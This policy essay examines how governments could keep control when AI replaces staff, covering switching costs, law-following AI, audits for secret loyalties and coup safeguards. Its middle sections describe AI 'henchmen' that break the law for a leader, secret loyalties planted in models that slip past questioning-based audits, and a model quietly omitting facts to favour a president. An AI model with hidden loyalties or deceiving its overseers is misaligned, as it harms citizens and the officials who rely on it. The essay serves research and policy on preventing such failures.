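A government can switch AI suppliers if it has the data, the legal right to move it, and another supplier that can do the job. To return the work to people, it also needs staff who know how to do it.

Those staff can take years to replace, because experienced people have to train the new ones. Suppose the hypothetical tax authority has kept only *S* of its 10,000 inspectors. If everyone who knows the job can train two recruits a year, and the recruits can then train others, the number of inspectors triples every year. After *t* years there are *S* × 3ᵗ, so the authority needs

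*t* = log(10,000/*S*)/log 3

years to get back to 10,000. With 600 inspectors left it would take about 2.6 years, and with 60 it would take about 4.7. With none, the authority would have to learn from old manuals, retired staff or other countries. The first few hundred inspectors a government keeps are therefore worth far more to it than the next few hundred.

The formula assumes that the remaining inspectors are still good at the job, but they may not be after years of approving an AI system's proposals. A 2025 study examined doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found growths in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22% afterward. The drop came within months, though other changes at the clinics could explain some of it. A government could protect its inspectors' skills by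 having them handle some cases from start to finish without AI, but it would lose some of the savings.

A government needs access to data and code to repair past mistakes as well as to do future work. Australia could refund Robodebt's victims because its agency had records of how it had calculated each debt. If a supplier's AI refused benefits and nobody recorded the reasons, officials might be unable to tell which of a million refusals were wrong. They would then have to review every refusal or leave some people without money they were owed.

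A supplier can also charge more when leaving is expensive. If switching to an equally good rival would cost a government *K*, and the new contract would last *T* years, the current supplier can charge up to *K*/*T* more per year than the rival before the government would save money by leaving. With a switching cost of $500 million and a five-year contract, that is an extra $100 million a year. Having three rivals won't help much if they all rent the same underlying model, or if none can read the old system's records.

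The table compares the two real cases with the hypothetical tax authority, assuming that it has 600 inspectors left.

| | Robodebt | The Pentagon and Claude | The automated tax authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who know the work | Many | Probably most, since Claude mainly assisted them | 600 out of 10,000 |
| Data and code | The agency controlled both | Claude ran on military networks, but Anthropic owned the model | The supplier holds the model and the records of its decisions |
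| Rival suppliers | Not needed | Several | Perhaps none that can use the old records |
| Leaders' wish to regain control | Weak until claimants went to court | Strong | Unknown |
| Time needed | Nearly five years from the first legal warning | About seven months | At least 2.6 years to retrain staff |

Money can make up for some of these weaknesses. A government without staff can hire a rival company or, if there is no rival, pay people to rebuild the old system. But money doesn't help if the people in charge don't want control back. Ministers may like having a system to blame for unpopular decisions. They may also have already spent the savings, at least on paper, as Australia's ministers had.

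A government would also have to pay for recovery before it saw the benefits. A minister who decides to rebuild the tax authority must immediately fund thousands of recruits, and must pay for both them and the AI while they train. With only 60 inspectors left, rebuilding would take longer than a normal four-year term, so her successor might get the credit.

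## What would keep officials answerable to citizens?

A minister is much more likely to pay for rebuilding a tax authority if voters, courts or legislators can punish her for leaving the work to a machine. Their power over her weakens if AI replaces the staff who might have refused her orders, or if a supplier can secretly pay her. It weakens more if the government no longer depends on its citizens' taxes. The table matches some proposed safeguards to these dangers.

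| Safeguard | What it should prevent | Who would enforce it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that puts the law above any leader | A leader using AI staff to carry out illegal orders | Testers before the government uses it, then courts | The leader changes the law or its official interpretation |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Someone secretly controlling the government's AI | Independent auditors | The auditors lack access, or work for the person they should be checking |
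| Buying from several suppliers | One hidden loyalty spreading through the whole state | Purchasing officials and legislators | All the suppliers give in to the same leader |
| Selling any model a company uses internally | One company keeping far better AI than everyone else | A regulator who can inspect the company | The model is too dangerous to sell |
| Asset disclosure and bans on holdings | Officials profiting from their own decisions | Ethics agencies and prosecutors | Relatives hold the assets, or the reward is a later job |
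| Random audits | Bribery and theft | An audit office and the courts | Nobody prosecutes |
| A tax on AI use | Government revenue collapsing when AI replaces workers | The tax authority and cloud companies | People run models on their own computers |
| A citizens' dividend | People losing both their income and their influence | Legislators, under pressure from voters | Legislators spend the money on something else |

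### AI that refuses illegal orders

Suppose the president's staff tell the automated tax authority to audit people who fund the opposition. US law makes it a crime for a president to request an audit of a particular taxpayer. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in government should refuse orders like this. They use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that breaks the law whenever this helps its user and the risk is low enough. A henchman would still obey many laws, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped by the police.

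Human officials who break the law risk prison or a lawsuit, but an AI agent has no such fear. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden under federal civil-rights law. But that law applies only to a "person", so if an AI agent ran the prison and the state was immune from lawsuits, he might have nobody to sue. They therefore recommend testing agents before they take on sensitive government work. Congress could also declare any official action by an untested agent void.

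AI systems can already read the law fairly well. In spring 2025 OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades on law school exams, according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Deciding what an agent should do when lawyers disagree is harder. An agent that relied on its own reading might act on a conclusion that no judge would accept. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but it would have to ignore the chance of bribing the judge or getting a presidential pardon. Many rules that bind the executive also never reach a court, so the agent would have little to base a prediction on.

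The US president can issue legal interpretations that bind the whole executive branch. A president could get around the law by issuing a memo if AI agents had to accept these interpretations, but letting agents reject them would give the people who trained and tested the agents a say over what the Constitution means. A single judge might also change the behaviour of every government agent overnight, so *Law-Following AI* suggests giving such disputes to a randomly chosen panel of judges.

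Law-following AI doesn't help much when the law is unjust. In an autocracy, it might report dissidents to the police. An elected leader who controlled the legislature could legalise what he wanted before ordering it, though he would have to do this in public, which would warn his opponents. Forethought therefore proposes another rule, that no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would have to pass through several senior officials, and judges might be able to veto them.

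Making AI agents obey the law is also technically difficult. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that developers can make such obedience last, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably follow any set of rules. An agent could pass every legal test and still serve someone other than citizens once it was working in government.

### Who checks for hidden loyalties, and who checks the checkers?

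Researchers have tested auditors by planting secrets in AI models and asking the auditors to find them. In one experiment, described in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, auditors who could study a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden goal, while a team that could only question it failed. Questioning looked more promising in *AuditBench* (2026), which gave an AI investigator various tools for examining 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty in international politics. The investigator did best with tools that helped it question the models.

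But a method that does best on a benchmark may still miss a determined plotter. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that people can already train secret loyalties into publicly available models in ways that this kind of questioning doesn't detect. Auditors of government AI should therefore get the weights and the training data too. Forethought would add the training code and its editing history. It also recommends taking a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training. This is a short string calculated from the file. It will no longer match if anyone alters the weights later, but it can't expose a loyalty that was already there when the fingerprint was taken.

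In the United States, every official body that could run these audits belongs to the executive branch. That branch also buys the companies' products, licenses exports of the chips they use and enforces competition law against them. Its auditors have good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign power, but much less to look for loyalty to the president. A company might also guess what the White House wanted and provide it without being asked.

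Federal purchasing rules issued in December 2025 leave much of this gap open. They let suppliers evaluate their own systems, according to Hickok (2026) in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*. They also exempt the Pentagon's national security systems, as Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out, and those are the systems coup plotters would most need.

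The Foundation for American Innovation proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, perhaps inside the Government Accountability Office, which already audits federal spending. This would work less well if the president's party controlled Congress and did not want the evaluator's findings. Forethought proposes giving information about the most powerful models to legislators from all the major parties, outside auditors and many of the company's own employees, so that the president would have to silence many more people.

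### Several suppliers, and models for sale

Forethought also wants armies to buy AI from several independent companies. Suppose a plotter has a 5% chance of secretly making any one company's AI loyal to him. If one company supplies the whole army, he has a 5% chance of controlling all of it. If three companies each supply a third, his chance of controlling at least two-thirds falls to about 0.7%.

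However, his chance of controlling at least one-third rises to about 14% (1 − 0.95³). A minority loyal to him could be enough for a coup if the other machines did nothing. Buying from several suppliers therefore makes a country safer only if the machines he doesn't control can recognise the lawful government and would defend it. The calculation assumes that the plotter's chances with each supplier are independent. That might be true for the head of one AI company, but a president could put pressure on all three at once.

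Cotra is more worried about a company that keeps its best AI for itself. She would require AI companies to sell any model they use internally, so that customers had access to the same abilities. She would also require them to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. An outside body would have to verify both.

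Some models may be too dangerous to sell to everyone, though. When the US government restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June, a strict version of Cotra's rule would have required the company to stop using the model too. Forethought would share powerful hacking abilities first with people who protect critical systems, and have several government bodies oversee military abilities. A company could also obey Cotra's rule on paper but charge more than anyone could afford. Even at a fair price, it might have enough chips to run a thousand copies of a model for every one its customers could run.

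### Making bribery riskier

Asset disclosure makes a corrupt official more likely to get caught, because an investigator can ask how a minister on a modest salary acquired a second house. A ban on owning AI shares removes one temptation, because a minister without any can't profit from them when her decision raises their price.

Both rules are easy to evade by putting assets in a relative's name, and neither prevents a supplier from hiring the minister after she leaves office. They can also be weak for powerful officials, where they matter most. The main US criminal law on conflicts of interest doesn't apply to the president, and a member of Congress who reports a share trade late normally pays a $200 fee.

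The evidence for random audits is much better, thanks to a programme that Brazil's federal government began in 2003. It chose municipalities by public lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two to check how the mayor had spent federal money. The auditors looked for unfinished buildings, fake receipts and companies that existed only on paper. They earned high salaries, worked in teams and couldn't choose which projects to inspect, so they were harder to bribe than most officials. Their head office published the findings online.

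By February 2015 the lotteries had selected 1,949 municipalities for audit, some more than once. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities that had been audited before with others being audited for the first time. Because a lottery had chosen both groups, they should have been similar apart from the earlier audit. Corruption was about 8% lower in the municipalities audited before. Where local media could spread the news, it also fell by 7.5% for each additional neighbouring municipality audited.

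The earlier audits made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, 20% more likely. Using a model of mayors' choices, Avis and colleagues estimate that fear of legal consequences explains 72% of the drop in corruption. They also estimate that raising the chance of an audit by a tenth would reduce corruption by 14.6% among first-term mayors and by 9.3% among second-term mayors, who can't run again. This suggests that audits can deter even people with no future in their posts, and officials who expect AI to take their jobs would be in a similar position.

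Most of the theft continued, though. The average municipality received 15 million reais a year in federal money. In a sample of audits, about 30% of the money had gone missing. At that rate, the average municipality would lose 4.5 million reais a year, and the audits saved roughly 570,000 of that. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, found that the same audits were good at removing corrupt politicians but did little about corrupt bureaucrats.

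A lottery also works best when there are thousands of similar places to check. A country has only one national tax system, so auditors should always examine that system's AI contract. A president has no government above him, as Brazil's mayors did, so an office that audits his AI contracts needs a budget and a director that he can't remove.

### Taxing AI and paying citizens

Honest officials might still neglect citizens if the government no longer needed their taxes. *Position*, the 2026 paper that proposes taxing AI use, cites a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of national income:

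(1 − *α*)/(1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* (alpha) is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and *ε* (epsilon) measures how strongly people reduce their taxable work when taxes rise. If *ε* is 0.5, the maximum is about 46% of national income when capital receives 40%, but less than 10% when capital receives 90%.

*Position* suggests making up for the loss with a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies usually count to measure and bill the use of their models. At a 10% rate, a company would owe 10 cents on each dollar of tokens it billed. The cloud company running the model would check the token count from outside. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate for that type of model, and as a last resort it would inspect the system itself. The money would go to the country where people used the AI, so a country without AI companies could still collect it.

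The tax would apply only to AI services sold to final consumers, not to those one business sells to another. A 10% tax would therefore replace $100 billion in lost wage taxes only if consumers bought $1 trillion of AI services. The tax would also miss people who run a free model on their own computers, and countries that lead in AI might try to block it.

A token tax would help the government's budget more than it would strengthen its incentive to serve citizens, because a government funded this way could do without their labour. It would still have some reason to keep them prosperous, since they would need money to buy the AI services it taxed. A royalty on AI exports would remove that reason too, because the buyers would be abroad.

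A citizens' dividend could give people a reason to defend their share of the wealth. Alaska has paid one every year since 1982 from a fund built on its oil revenue. According to the Anchorage Daily News' *We must elect leaders to save the PFD and the Permanent Fund* (2018), Governor Jay Hammond hoped the dividend would create a "militant ring of dividend recipients" to stop politicians from raiding the fund. This worked for a long time. In a 1999 advisory vote, for example, 83% of voters rejected using some of the fund's earnings to pay for government.

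Only an ordinary law protected the dividend itself. In the late 1990s, supporters of a proposal in the Alaska Legislature warned that a simple majority and the governor could abolish it, and they wanted any cut to require a popular vote. Alaska never adopted that requirement. In 2016, when the state was short of money, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the payout, cutting it from $2,052 to $1,022 a person, according to KTOO's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD cuts*. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled the following year that the fund's income goes through the normal budget process, including vetoes, as the Alaska Department of Law explains.

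Politicians have set the amount every year since. The old formula is still in state law, but legislators don't have to follow it, according to the Juneau Empire, and they widely consider it unaffordable, according to Fortune (2025). The fund now pays for more than half of the state's operations in an ordinary year, so dividends compete with schools and health care for money. In April 2026 the Republican minority in Alaska's House argued for paying the full formula amount, while the majority preferred to spend more on services, according to News From The States (2026). The 2025 dividend of $1,000 was the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation. The 2026 dividend was the same, though high oil prices allowed an extra $200 towards energy costs, according to Sabbatini's *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* (2026).

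### Could the government simply repeal all this?

Almost every safeguard here depends on a law or contract that a government could change once it no longer needed its citizens. In Alaska, for example, politicians halved the dividend even though Alaskans could vote them out and the state still needed their work. This was a fairly mild betrayal, if it was one at all, because the money stayed in the fund, whose earnings later helped pay for public services. A government with less to fear from its people could go much further.

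The usual reply is that rights granted early create people who will defend them. Alaska's experience also partly supports this. Its dividend has survived for 44 years, and the Juneau Empire notes that legislators have approved larger dividends in election years since 2020. The fund's principal has been more secure than the dividend because the state constitution protects it and voters would have to approve any amendment. A country that wanted an AI dividend to last should therefore put both the fund and the dividend formula in its constitution.

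Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards against a coup. But it argues that removing some of them would require other people's consent, since a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms by itself, and legislators would resist losing access to information. It also thinks many officials would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even a removable obstacle could stop them. The argument about suppliers looks weaker now that the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic over its terms.

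People need some way to enforce their rights. Even a constitutional right to a dividend may be worthless once machines that obey only the president have replaced the police and soldiers. The most urgent rules are therefore those about whom automated police and soldiers obey. Governments should settle these rules before buying the machines, while human police and soldiers can still enforce them.

### Could AI help people watch officials?

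AI could greatly reduce the work some kinds of oversight require. Suppose a benefits agency's AI makes a million decisions a year and wrongly refuses 2% of claims. An audit office that checked 200 random decisions by hand would have a 98% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). It could then have a different AI system search the other decisions for the same mistake. O'Keefe and colleagues think governments may have to use trusted AI to monitor untrusted AI, because people won't be able to keep up on their own. Forethought proposes designing AI systems to alert independent outsiders if anyone asks for help with a coup.

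Legislators' own AI would help them less if it had the same flaws as the executive's. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that congressional offices mostly use the same commercial products as the public, and that government offices all draw on a handful of models. If one of those models slightly favoured the president, it might omit an awkward fact from memos in hundreds of offices. A legislature could reduce this risk by using a different supplier from the executive and keeping some staff who read the original documents.

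AI can also expose wrongdoing without anyone being punished for it. Avis and colleagues estimated what would happen if every Brazilian municipality had access to news of its neighbours' audits. The effect was modest, partly because some mayors would learn that audits were less likely than they had feared. More frequent audits and tougher punishments reduced corruption much more. An AI system that found ten times as many suspicious contracts would deter few officials if the courts could hear no more cases than before.
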